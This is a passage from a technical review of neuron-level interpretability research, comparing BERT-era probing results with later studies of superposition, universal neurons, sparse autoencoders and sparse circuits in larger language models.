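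De Varda and colleagues found the same when the targets were linguistic. The original axes beat random ones by an average of 0.018 for judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses. Depending on the type of property, the original axes did better in nine to twelve of the twelve models. In every model, linear readouts also concentrated their weight on fewer neurons in the original axes. But searching for the best rotation improved the match much more than going from random to original axes had, except in comparisons with brain recordings, where the gain was smaller. They call the original axes "partially canonical".

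If BERT is similar, rotating its activations would raise the neuron counts a little, and 400 neurons would suffice mostly for reasons unrelated to the choice of axes. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that different language models have similar layers but very different individual neurons.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found even less sign of special axes in networks of BERT-base's dimensions, with twelve layers of 768 neurons, trained to predict the next word. Oskin trained copies from different random seeds and compared their frames, the sets of axes in which they held their intermediate content. Two copies had frames about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated frames would be. Networks with a fixed random rotation inserted halfway through also trained to the same quality, in 25 runs with thirteen different rotations. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its averages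 exclude runs that failed to converge, including four of the nine ordinary training runs. The result is compatible with the weak preference that de Varda and colleagues measured, since training could be able to settle on any frame and still slightly favour the axes.

### Outlier dimensions

A few of BERT's axes are clearly special. BERT's layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight and adds a learned bias. In a handful of coordinates, the same ones in layer after layer, these weights and biases are unusually large. *BERT Busters* (2021) showed that disabling a few of these outlier dimensions, which changes less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters, significantly disrupts performance in six models of the BERT family. XLNet and GPT-2 also had outlier dimensions, but the effect of disabling them varied.

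Disabling one outlier dimension in BERT-base means setting 24 numbers to zero, a weight and a bias in each of twelve layers, according to *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports a high correlation between the size of a token's outlier values and how often the token occurred in the training data.

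They probably come from Adam, the standard algorithm for training transformers, which scales the update of every weight separately. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4), but Adam's first step divides each number by its own size and moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0), which is the direction of the gradient. The path of training therefore depends on the axes, even when the architecture does not.

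*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested this with OrthoAdam, a variant of the algorithm that rotates the gradients before computing the averages that set the size of each update, so those averages no longer follow the axes of the model's weights. The outlier activations in the hidden states almost disappeared. The preference for individual axes also grows during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in random seed. The advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. They suggest that Adam may act through the weights by which MLP neurons write to the stream. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons could take on their tuning.

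For the BERT-era rankings, outlier dimensions are mainly a confound. A probe is penalized less for using a neuron whose activation varies widely, and a neuron that tracks word frequency would help the probe identify "to" and the determiners, which are among the most common words in English. Some of the focus on function words could therefore come from outlier dimensions rather than grammar. Researchers could test this conjecture by removing the outlier dimensions, rescaling the remaining neurons to equal variance and ranking them again.

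### Some properties need more neurons than others

Superposition offers an explanation for why "to" needs few neurons and plural proper nouns need many. In the toy networks, frequent and important features got a dimension to themselves, and rarer ones had to share. If that carries over to neurons, common properties should be focused and rare ones distributed. The next table compares this prediction with the findings of Durrani and colleagues and the group's 2023 article. The entries for frequency and vocabulary are rough judgements about English newspaper text, which is what the part-of-speech probes learned from:

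| Property | How common | Different words it covers | Neurons predicted from frequency | Neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | Common | One | Few | Few |
| Determiners | Very common | A few dozen | Few | Few |
| Plural proper nouns | Uncommon | Open-ended | Many | Many |
| Interjections | Very rare | Few in regular use | Many | Few |
| Nouns and verbs | Very common | Many thousands | Few | Many |

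The prediction holds for three of the five rows. Classifying properties by how many different words they cover gives the correct result for all five, and it also fitted the results for months and nouns in the LSTMs.

The superposition account can be defended in several ways. "Noun" may not be a single feature. If BERT has separate features for people, places, tools and so on, a probe for nouns has to combine many of them, however common nouns are. Interjections are probably less rare in BERT's training data than in a newspaper, since that data included books, where characters say "oh" and "well". The toy networks also did not store the rarest features at all. If BERT has no feature for interjections, the probe's list of neurons would be short because it found little to use, not because a few neurons represent interjections. But each defense relies on a fact about BERT's features that nobody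 had measured, so if all of them are allowed, superposition would fit almost any pattern.

The prediction also doesn't apply directly to hidden-state neurons. In the toy networks, a feature has its own dimension when its direction is at right angles to those of all other features. That direction need not line up with any neuron, so in BERT's hidden state even such a feature could be spread across all 768 neurons. A feature's frequency predicts how many neurons it uses only where features tend to line up with neurons, which is why Gurnee and colleagues looked for this pattern in MLP neurons.

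A fair test would use properties that cover similar numbers of words but differ in how often they occur in the model's training data. Each probe would get equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that rarity couldn't shorten its list of neurons. If the rarer properties still needed more neurons, and this held for MLP neurons but not after their activations were rotated, that would support the superposition explanation. If the number of neurons instead followed a property's vocabulary size, the test would not support superposition.

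### Neurons that serve several properties

Durrani and colleagues found that BERT's top neurons were shared by several labels, while XLNet's were mostly exclusive to one. On the face of it, the overlap in BERT is what we would expect from superposition, since a network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron.

Features in random directions would share few of their top neurons. In a layer of 768 neurons, the 30 that contribute most to one direction and the 30 that contribute most to another would have only about one neuron in common by chance (30 × 30/768 ≈ 1.2). Heavy sharing therefore suggests that the directions are related, or that a few neurons are useful for almost everything. Many part-of-speech labels are related, and outlier dimensions could be these widely useful neurons.

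The method itself can also produce sharing. A word has only one part of speech, so evidence for one label is evidence against the others. A neuron that responds only to nouns can get a large positive weight for nouns and a large negative one for verbs. The ranking uses absolute weights, so this neuron would appear on both lists despite having a single meaning.

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to look at everything that activates a shared neuron, as Olah and colleagues did for the cat-and-car neuron, and check whether its uses are unrelated. Even unrelated uses wouldn't establish superposition in the hidden state, where rotated features could also explain them. Shi and colleagues base their definition on the angles between feature directions, which could settle the question but are hard to measure precisely enough. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have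 a cosine of about 0.04, and errors in estimating the directions could easily hide an overlap that small, so counting the features is more promising.

In the redundancy experiments, a classifier using only the 768 neurons of layer 7 chose the correct CCG supertag out of 1,272 for 91.9% of words. This isn't evidence of superposition, even though there are more supertags than neurons. Superposition requires features that can be active together and that one decoder can recover separately, whereas each word has exactly one supertag. A linear classifier can separate any number of mutually exclusive labels in two dimensions by placing them around a circle. Supertags also consist of a smaller set of reusable parts, and the rarest supertags barely affect the accuracy.

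### Are dimensions scarce or plentiful?

Superposition is meant to explain how a network represents its features when it has too few dimensions to give each one its own. Dalvi and colleagues reported that 85% of BERT's neurons could be removed. If both are right, BERT makes its features share dimensions even though it leaves most of its space unused.

The finding that 85% of neurons are redundant is mostly compatible with superposition, because the 9,984 neurons are thirteen successive states of one 768-dimensional vector. The 792 neurons that remained for word labelling are about as many as one state contains. The experiment shows that a classifier doesn't need all thirteen states, but it doesn't test whether 768 dimensions are enough for the features in any one of them.

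The test of removability was also easy to pass. Dalvi and colleagues judged it by eleven tasks, each of which depends on only a small part of the activation space. A linear classifier with 44 labels depends only on the differences between 44 scores, so it uses at most 43 directions. By the same reasoning, semantic tagging uses at most 72 and chunking 21. The seven GLUE tasks use eight in total, two for the task with three answers and one for each of the others, which have two answers or a single score. Leaving aside CCG supertagging, the tasks together use at most 144 directions, and everything else that BERT represents could be removed without affecting them.

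BERT has a harder task than these classifiers because it must predict hidden words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Suppose that each vocabulary item has its own feature and that we remove half of the 768 neurons at random. Under the estimate for random directions, the interference rises from 0.16 to 0.23. Accuracy on a task that checks one feature falls from 99.9% to 98.6%, which an evaluation could easily miss. A readout that checks all 30,000 features would go from about 30 false alarms per word to about 430. Removing neurons can therefore do little harm to a classifier but a lot of harm to BERT's word prediction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found a similar contrast between classification and document search when they shortened text embeddings.

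Some evidence suggests that language models have too few dimensions at their output. Shi and colleagues describe work by Liu and others (2025), who treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature. Their toy model predicts that the loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the width m grows, and they compared this prediction with the losses of open language models of different widths. The comparison supports superposition in the last step, where a model turns its vector into word predictions. Liu and others did not measure the intermediate layers, where the BERT-era studies found most of their neurons.

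Measures of how many dimensions a layer uses can suggest the opposite. Oskin calculates the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ's are the variances of the activations along their principal directions. In ordinary networks of BERT-base's width, it was only about 25 through the layers that hold intermediate content. This sounds like a great deal of empty space, but the ratio mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance. If ten directions have a variance of 100 and the other 758 have a variance of 1, the ratio is 31, although the layer uses all 768.

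Oskin also trained networks under a pressure that kept every layer's content close to the directions used for the final prediction. This reduced the participation ratio from about 25 to 14, but the networks predicted text as well as before and scored within the normal range on two benchmarks. Even tests of the whole model can therefore miss a substantial change in how it uses its dimensions.

The two accounts predict different damage when researchers remove neurons from the running model. If neurons hold spare copies, performance should stay level until the last copies are removed and then drop sharply, as Shilov and colleagues saw with the six neurons that respond to "an". If features overlap and are spread across the layer, each removal should add a little interference, and the damage should appear first in weakly represented features, which in the toy model are the rare and unimportant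 ones.

Antverg and Belinkov came closest to running this experiment when they zeroed neurons in multilingual BERT, but they didn't hide any words from the model, and they counted errors on common and rare words together. Hiding words and scoring rare ones separately would show whether the neurons that seemed unnecessary could be removed without harming the model's predictions.

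## 2023 to 2026: tests on the neurons of larger language models

The BERT-era studies counted how many hidden-state neurons a probe needs for a property, but rarely checked what else activated those neurons. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues did the same count for MLP neurons, then recorded the activations of the neurons they found on large amounts of ordinary text. They used seven Pythia models, which are GPT-style language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The models range from 70 million weights and 12,288 MLP neurons to 6.9 billion weights and 524,288 MLP neurons.

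They probed for over 100 features in ten groups. Three groups are grammatical: 16 parts of speech, 29 relations between words (such as subject and object) and 22 features such as past tense and plural. The other seven groups cover the language of a text, the programming language of a piece of code, the source of a document, particular compound words, LaTeX markup, surface properties such as capital letters, and facts about people, such as their occupation.

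### Probes that use at most k neurons

For each feature, Gurnee and colleagues trained a yes-or-no probe, a linear classifier that could use at most k neurons from one layer. They varied k from 1 to 256 to see how quickly the scores rose. Choosing the neurons is hard because a layer of Pythia-160M has 3,072 MLP neurons, which can form 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion sets of three.

The quickest method scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on positive and on negative examples, the idea behind Probeless. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on those, and repeats with smaller and smaller sets. Optimal sparse probing uses an algorithm that can prove, given enough time, that no other set of k neurons would fit the training data better.

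This last method addresses Antverg and Belinkov's objection that a strong classifier can make a poor ranking look good, because the quality of a provably best set doesn't depend on a ranking. Gurnee and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on the chosen neurons for every selection method, so a difference in scores must come from the neurons. However, the proof covers only the 50 neurons with the largest difference in averages, because the algorithm ignored the rest to save time, and it often reached its one-minute limit before finishing.

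They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the part-of-speech data a fifth of the examples are positive, so a probe that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. The next table gives averages over all features and models, using the best layer for each:

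| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |
| Difference between averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights of an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |

One well-chosen neuron accounts for most of the performance, and adding seven more improves the score by only 0.06 to 0.09. The simplest selection method performs nearly as well as the one with a proof, which suggests that the BERT-era rankings were less of a problem than critics feared, at least for very small sets. Randomly chosen neurons catch up as k grows, as they did in BERT.

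For parts of speech, the relation between k and the score was very similar in small and large models. Some of the best neurons for grammatical labels didn't match the labels exactly. In Pythia-6.9B, a neuron in layer 8 responded to every passive verb, but also to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles, so it has high recall and low precision for "passive verb". A neuron in layer 9 responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones, so it has high precision and low recall for "verb". A label may therefore need several neurons because the network groups verbs differently from linguists.

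Prefixes and suffixes were an exception. A probe on a whole layer detected them fairly well, but no small set of MLP neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the token's embedding already contains this information, so MLP neurons don't have to compute it. This fits the finding that BERT's suffix neurons were in its lowest layers, because those were hidden-state neurons, which could carry the embedding directly.

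A feature that needs several neurons is not necessarily in superposition. "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so a probe for "athlete" would need all of them, although each neuron could have a single meaning. A feature such as "living female soccer player" could combine three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. In both cases a probe that uses one neuron (k = 1) does badly and a probe that uses a few does well, which superposition also predicts.

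### "Social security" and the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues expected superposition in the early layers, because a model has to recombine words there that the tokeniser has separated. "Social security", for example, is two tokens and means something different from its parts. There are far more phrases like this than neurons. The researchers chose 21 of them and, for each, trained probes on 2,000 passages that end in the phrase and 8,000 that end in a word pair containing only one of its two words, such as "social media".

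For every phrase, they found many single neurons that separated the two kinds of passage almost perfectly. By BERT-era standards, these phrases were highly focused. But on a much larger sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated this neuron most strongly contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". So the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it responds to in real models too, as the toy networks had suggested.

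No single neuron identifies "social security" in ordinary text, but Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose sum separates it almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Here is how this can work, with made-up activations:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
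| credit card | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrase than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron can isolate that phrase. A threshold of 2 on the sum of the three neurons works, because "social security" is the only phrase they all respond to. A word can also complete only one two-word phrase at a time, so the errors that made the pentagon fail when several features were active together can't occur here.

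Gurnee and colleagues believe they found the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They observed directly that neurons have many meanings and that a phrase is spread over several neurons. They argue only indirectly that there are more features than neurons, on the grounds that GPT-3 has five million MLP neurons and probably stores information about more people than that.

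They also tested the main alternative, that the features are merely at an angle to the neuron axes. In four early layers of Pythia-1B, they compared the 50 neurons that best predicted each phrase with the 50 best axes after a random change of axes. The original neurons predicted the phrases better, which suggests that a small number of neurons represent each phrase and that each of these neurons also helps represent many other phrases.

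They looked for further evidence in the weights. Suppose that n features never occur together and that a network places them evenly around a circle, like the pentagon but with n corners. If the directions have length α and the bias is b, the network recovers every feature exactly when the active feature comes out at 1 and its nearest neighbours at 0:

α² + b = 1

α² · cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)), and b follows:

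| Features on the circle | Length of each direction | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 12 | 2.73 | −6.46 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 |

Packing in more features therefore requires larger weights and more negative biases. In the Pythia models, this combination stood out in roughly the first quarter of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that these layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. They note that other causes could produce the same pattern. They also note that their construction describes how a layer stores features, but that MLP neurons compute features as well. A later study of GPT-2, described below, gives another reason to be cautious about their conclusion.

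### Neurons for French and for Go

In the toy networks, the most important features got a dimension to themselves. Gurnee and colleagues guessed that the language of a text, or the fact that it is code, would be important enough to get its own neuron. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage, trained probes with k = 1, and checked the best neurons token by token. In the middle layers they found neurons that seem to respond to only one context. One neuron in Pythia-1B responds to the word "return" in Go programs but not in programs in other languages.

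They then set one such neuron to zero on every token and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Without its French neuron, the 70-million-weight model's loss on French text rose by 8%, while other contexts were almost unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that do the same job, so a neuron can have a single meaning even though the network spreads that meaning over many neurons. Removing neurons for facts about people one at a time also had very little effect, and Gurnee and colleagues mention redundancy as one possible reason, citing Dalvi and colleagues.

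They stress that it is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons switch off in comments. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which rarely appeared in the probe's data because they are uncommon in a random sample of text.

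### What changes with size

On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models. Facts about people and programming languages became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. But results for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some simple surface properties needed fewer neurons in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two opposing processes. Larger models have room for rarer features, so a neuron for hockey players might appear only above a certain size. A larger model may also replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, a small model could have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capital letters then needs more neurons in the large model, even though each neuron is easier to interpret. The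 number of neurons for one label can therefore rise or fall with model size, so the BERT counts can't be extrapolated to larger models.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In 2018, Bau and colleagues looked for matching neurons in separately trained LSTMs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did the same for MLP neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five GPT-2 small models that differed only in their random starting weights, and five GPT-2 medium models that differed in the same way. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models of the same size whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens.

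Any pattern of activation will correlate with something if there are thousands of neurons to choose from. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the axes of the other copy's layers, roughly a rotation, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among mixed axes)

If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.80 on the original axes and 0.25 on the mixed ones, its excess correlation is 0.55. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a cut-off that they say has no deeper justification. About 1.3% of neurons passed in both GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

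These few neurons usually had clear interpretations. The most common type, found mostly in the first two layers, responds to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it. Others track the previous word, the position in the text or a topic. Neurons for negation, plurals and verb forms were spread over the whole network. Gurnee and colleagues point out that these resemble the neurons that Dalvi, Durrani and others had found with probes. So some grammatical properties have dedicated neurons, and these reappear across training runs.

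Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights and much more negative biases than other neurons in the same layer. The 2023 study had taken these traits as a sign of superposition in the early layers. But a neuron with one rare meaning also needs a negative bias to keep it off the rest of the time, so these traits are poor evidence that a neuron has many meanings.

More surprisingly, many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model. One possible cause is weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights during training and so favours sharing a task between similar neurons, as the L2 penalty does in a probe. However, Gurnee and colleagues found very few pairs with nearly identical weights, which they think favours two other explanations. The neurons may compute the same thing with different errors, so that their average is more reliable, or they may respond to a common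 feature while each also responds to different rare ones.

The last possibility matters for BERT because the same neurons could be in superposition and also appear redundant. On the most common phrases, neurons A, B and C in the table above could look like copies of one another, as they do for "social security". A researcher who tested only that phrase would conclude that two of them are redundant, but removing those two would make "social security" indistinguishable from other phrases that the remaining neuron responds to.

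Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. Lowering the cut-off for universality to 0.4 gave a share of 11.33% at the last stage, and raising it to 0.6 gave 2.41%, so the share depends heavily on the definition.

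They also found that setting all universal neurons to zero in the running model changed its predictions substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Zeroing all the other neurons, they report, changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small needs only about one in twenty of its MLP neurons, a far stronger claim than anyone had made about BERT. The study was short and used a relatively small sample of text, so this result would need replication before we could rely on it. The finding that universal neurons matter is easier to accept.

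For the 1 to 5% of neurons that recur across training runs, the evidence favours few neurons per feature. It suggests that the other neurons respond to different things in different runs, even when the architecture and training data are the same. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They studied small models, and universal neurons may be rarer in larger ones.

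### Same word or same meaning?

A neuron that responds to both the lender and riverside senses of "bank" looks polysemantic, but it may simply respond to the word. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the overlap between neurons comes from shared words. They tested nine models, from BERT-base and ELECTRA-base (110 million weights) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion).

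They took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had marked the meaning of each word, and compared the MLP activations on pairs of sentences. The pairs vary in two ways, with made-up similarities in brackets:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in two sentences (0.35) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) (0.30) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms (0.15) | two unrelated words (0.10) |

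The comparison that matters is between the two mixed cases. Their measure is

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

which is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.35 − 0.10) = 0.6 in the example. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more alike than sharing a meaning does. If the two effects simply add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa report that they roughly do, we can turn R into a percentage. Call the effect of a shared word F and the effect of a shared meaning M. Then R = (F − M)/(F + M), and the word's share of the total effect is F/(F + M) = (1 + R)/2. In the example, the shared word accounts for 80%.

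The last column of the next table converts their lowest value for each model in this way:

| Model | R in the first layer | Lowest R in any layer | Word's share at the lowest R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 63% |

R was positive in every layer of every model they tested. It generally fell with depth, as expected if the model gradually resolves which meaning applies. Much of the effect comes from the embeddings, where R was already 0.71 to 0.89. R was barely higher in GPT-2's first layer than in its embeddings, and it was lower in BERT's first layer than in its embeddings.

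Fewer than 1% of neurons distinguished the two meanings clearly, meaning that their average activations on the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations. In GPT-2, a probe on neurons of this kind identified the right sense 91% of the time, against 42% for neurons that responded alike to both. Ait Hou and Hwa had chosen the groups by how well they separate the senses, so part of this gap comes from the selection. Probes on either group identified the word itself about 85% of the time, so the word's identity was spread over many neurons, while its meaning was easiest to read from a few.

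Shared words explain only some of this apparent polysemanticity. Among ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score to account for neurons that detect words, they reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4% of GPT-2's polysemantic neurons, which they call a conservative lower bound. A shared word can't explain why a neuron responds to both "prime factors" and "International Covenant", so the confound reduces the evidence for superposition without removing it.

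Ait Hou and Hwa's study supports the suspicion that probes in the BERT era did well partly by recognising words. They tested the meanings of ambiguous words, and a similar design for parts of speech would show how much of the grammatical information goes beyond word identity.

### What sparse autoencoders recover

If a layer's features overlap, a researcher could try to find the feature directions instead of reading neurons one by one. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. Templeton and colleagues describe the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activities, and its decoder adds up one direction per active feature to rebuild x:

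f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ f_i · d_i, summed over all features i

Here e_i and d_i are the encoder's and decoder's vectors for feature i, and b_i and c are constants. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ f_i · |d_i|

The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which favours explanations that use few features.

The made-up neurons A, B and C show why this can work. These three polysemantic neurons represent four phrases. On "social security" their activations are (1, 1, 1). A dictionary with one direction of length 1 for each phrase can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways. It can use the "social security" direction alone, with an activity of √3 ≈ 1.73, or combine "prime factors", "blood pressure" and "credit card" with an activity of 1 each, for a total of 3. The penalty is lower for the first, which is also the correct one. On "prime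 factors" the activations are (1.5, 0, 0), and the "prime factors" direction alone gives the lowest penalty.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some features represented the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience or errors in code. Many responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Changing a feature's activity changed the model's output in the expected way. Dictionaries had to be larger to include features for concepts mentioned less often, which fits the idea of a long tail of rare features.

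Anthropic doesn't disclose the width of the residual stream, but language models have thousands of dimensions, not millions. Finding over a million features in one layer therefore seems to be direct evidence for superposition, which counting polysemantic neurons could not provide, but the researcher chooses the number of features in the dictionary. About 2% of features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features in the same layer of the same model. A larger dictionary may find rarer features or split one feature into several, so these counts don't measure how many features the model has.

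The reconstructions also left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. We would expect a smaller remainder if superposition produced all of a layer's structure and the dictionary had found the right features.

Ait Hou and Hwa used existing dictionaries for GPT-2's residual stream and for Pythia-410M to check whether dictionary features separate the meanings of a word. Of the features active on ambiguous words, 18 to 36% blended the senses, responding about equally to both. A larger dictionary didn't reduce this share, which in GPT-2's first layer was 31.7% with 32,000 features and 32.6% with 128,000. One feature blended the senses of 232 words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, although an automatic system had labelled it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs.

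Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that a feature that responds to "bank" in both senses can still have a single meaning, the word "bank". Such features are a problem mainly for someone who wants to edit how a model handles one sense without affecting the other. It is harder to argue that the feature for 232 words has a single meaning. Neither kind of feature shows that dictionaries fail to undo superposition, but a dictionary feature is not necessarily a concept in the ordinary sense.

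*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and others and by Wu and others, for the observation that supervised methods often do better than sparse dictionaries, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders. This is unsurprising for a labelled property, because a supervised probe learns the best direction for it from examples, while a dictionary divides its features among everything in the layer and may have none that matches. So a dictionary is more useful for discovering features that nobody thought to label than for measuring how well a layer represents a known one.

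Dictionaries support both the focused and the distributed view of neurons. They describe each token with few features, but each feature is a direction that can involve every neuron in the layer.

### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether the dictionaries are necessary. Researchers who trace circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour, had mostly turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed neurons were too entangled to use. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on subject-verb agreement, a task familiar from BERT-era research. After "The parents" the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

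To find the circuit, they compare each sentence with a version whose subject has the other number, such as "The parent". Each neuron gets an importance score:

score = (activation on the sentence − activation on the changed sentence) × slope of m with respect to the neuron

If a neuron's activation is 2 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and m rises by 0.4 for each unit of activation, the neuron's score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Computing this slope in a deep network is unreliable because of the nonlinear steps. Their method, RelP, holds those steps fixed at their values on the given sentence, which makes the calculation linear. They use this simplification only to rank the neurons, and they test the result on the original model.

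The circuit is the set of neurons with the highest scores. To test it, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and compute

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the whole model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with no neurons and 4.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. They then do the reverse. They set only the circuit to its averages, leave all the other neurons running and apply the same formula. This second number, which they call completeness, should be close to 0. If it isn't, some other part of the network can do the same job.

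About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The neuron sets from the BERT-era probes were sufficient for a probe, but a new probe often did well without them. In contrast, disabling these 200 neurons leaves the model unable to choose the right verb form reliably. With RelP, a circuit of neurons was about as small as a circuit of sparse autoencoder features that performed equally well. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported this.

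Earlier work had usually measured the output of the MLP, after the matrix W_out has mapped it back to the width of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of these output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of MLP neurons. This is expected because one MLP neuron usually writes to all of the stream's thousands of coordinates. BERT's hidden-state neurons are coordinates of the same kind, so a property that takes hundreds of them may take only a few MLP neurons, although none of these studies has repeated the BERT counts on MLP neurons.

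These results suggest that each behaviour depends on few neurons, but they don't show that those neurons have only one meaning. The agreement sentences follow four simple templates. The neurons that respond to "social security" also looked dedicated on a narrow set of passages, but not when Gurnee and colleagues ran them on ordinary text. A network in superposition could easily use the same 200 neurons for agreement and for unrelated purposes elsewhere. In Arora and colleagues' second, more specific case, the model has to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. A small set of neurons represents the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changes the answer.

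Researchers can try to keep neurons from mixing features during training, instead of separating the features afterwards. Arora and colleagues cite Gao and others (2025), who trained models directly to have sparse circuits. One way to do this is to force most weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. This training pushes models towards using few neurons. Such models can show whether a network is able to work without heavy mixing, and how much performance it loses, but they can't show how an ordinary network such as BERT arranges its features, because BERT wasn't trained to have sparse connections.
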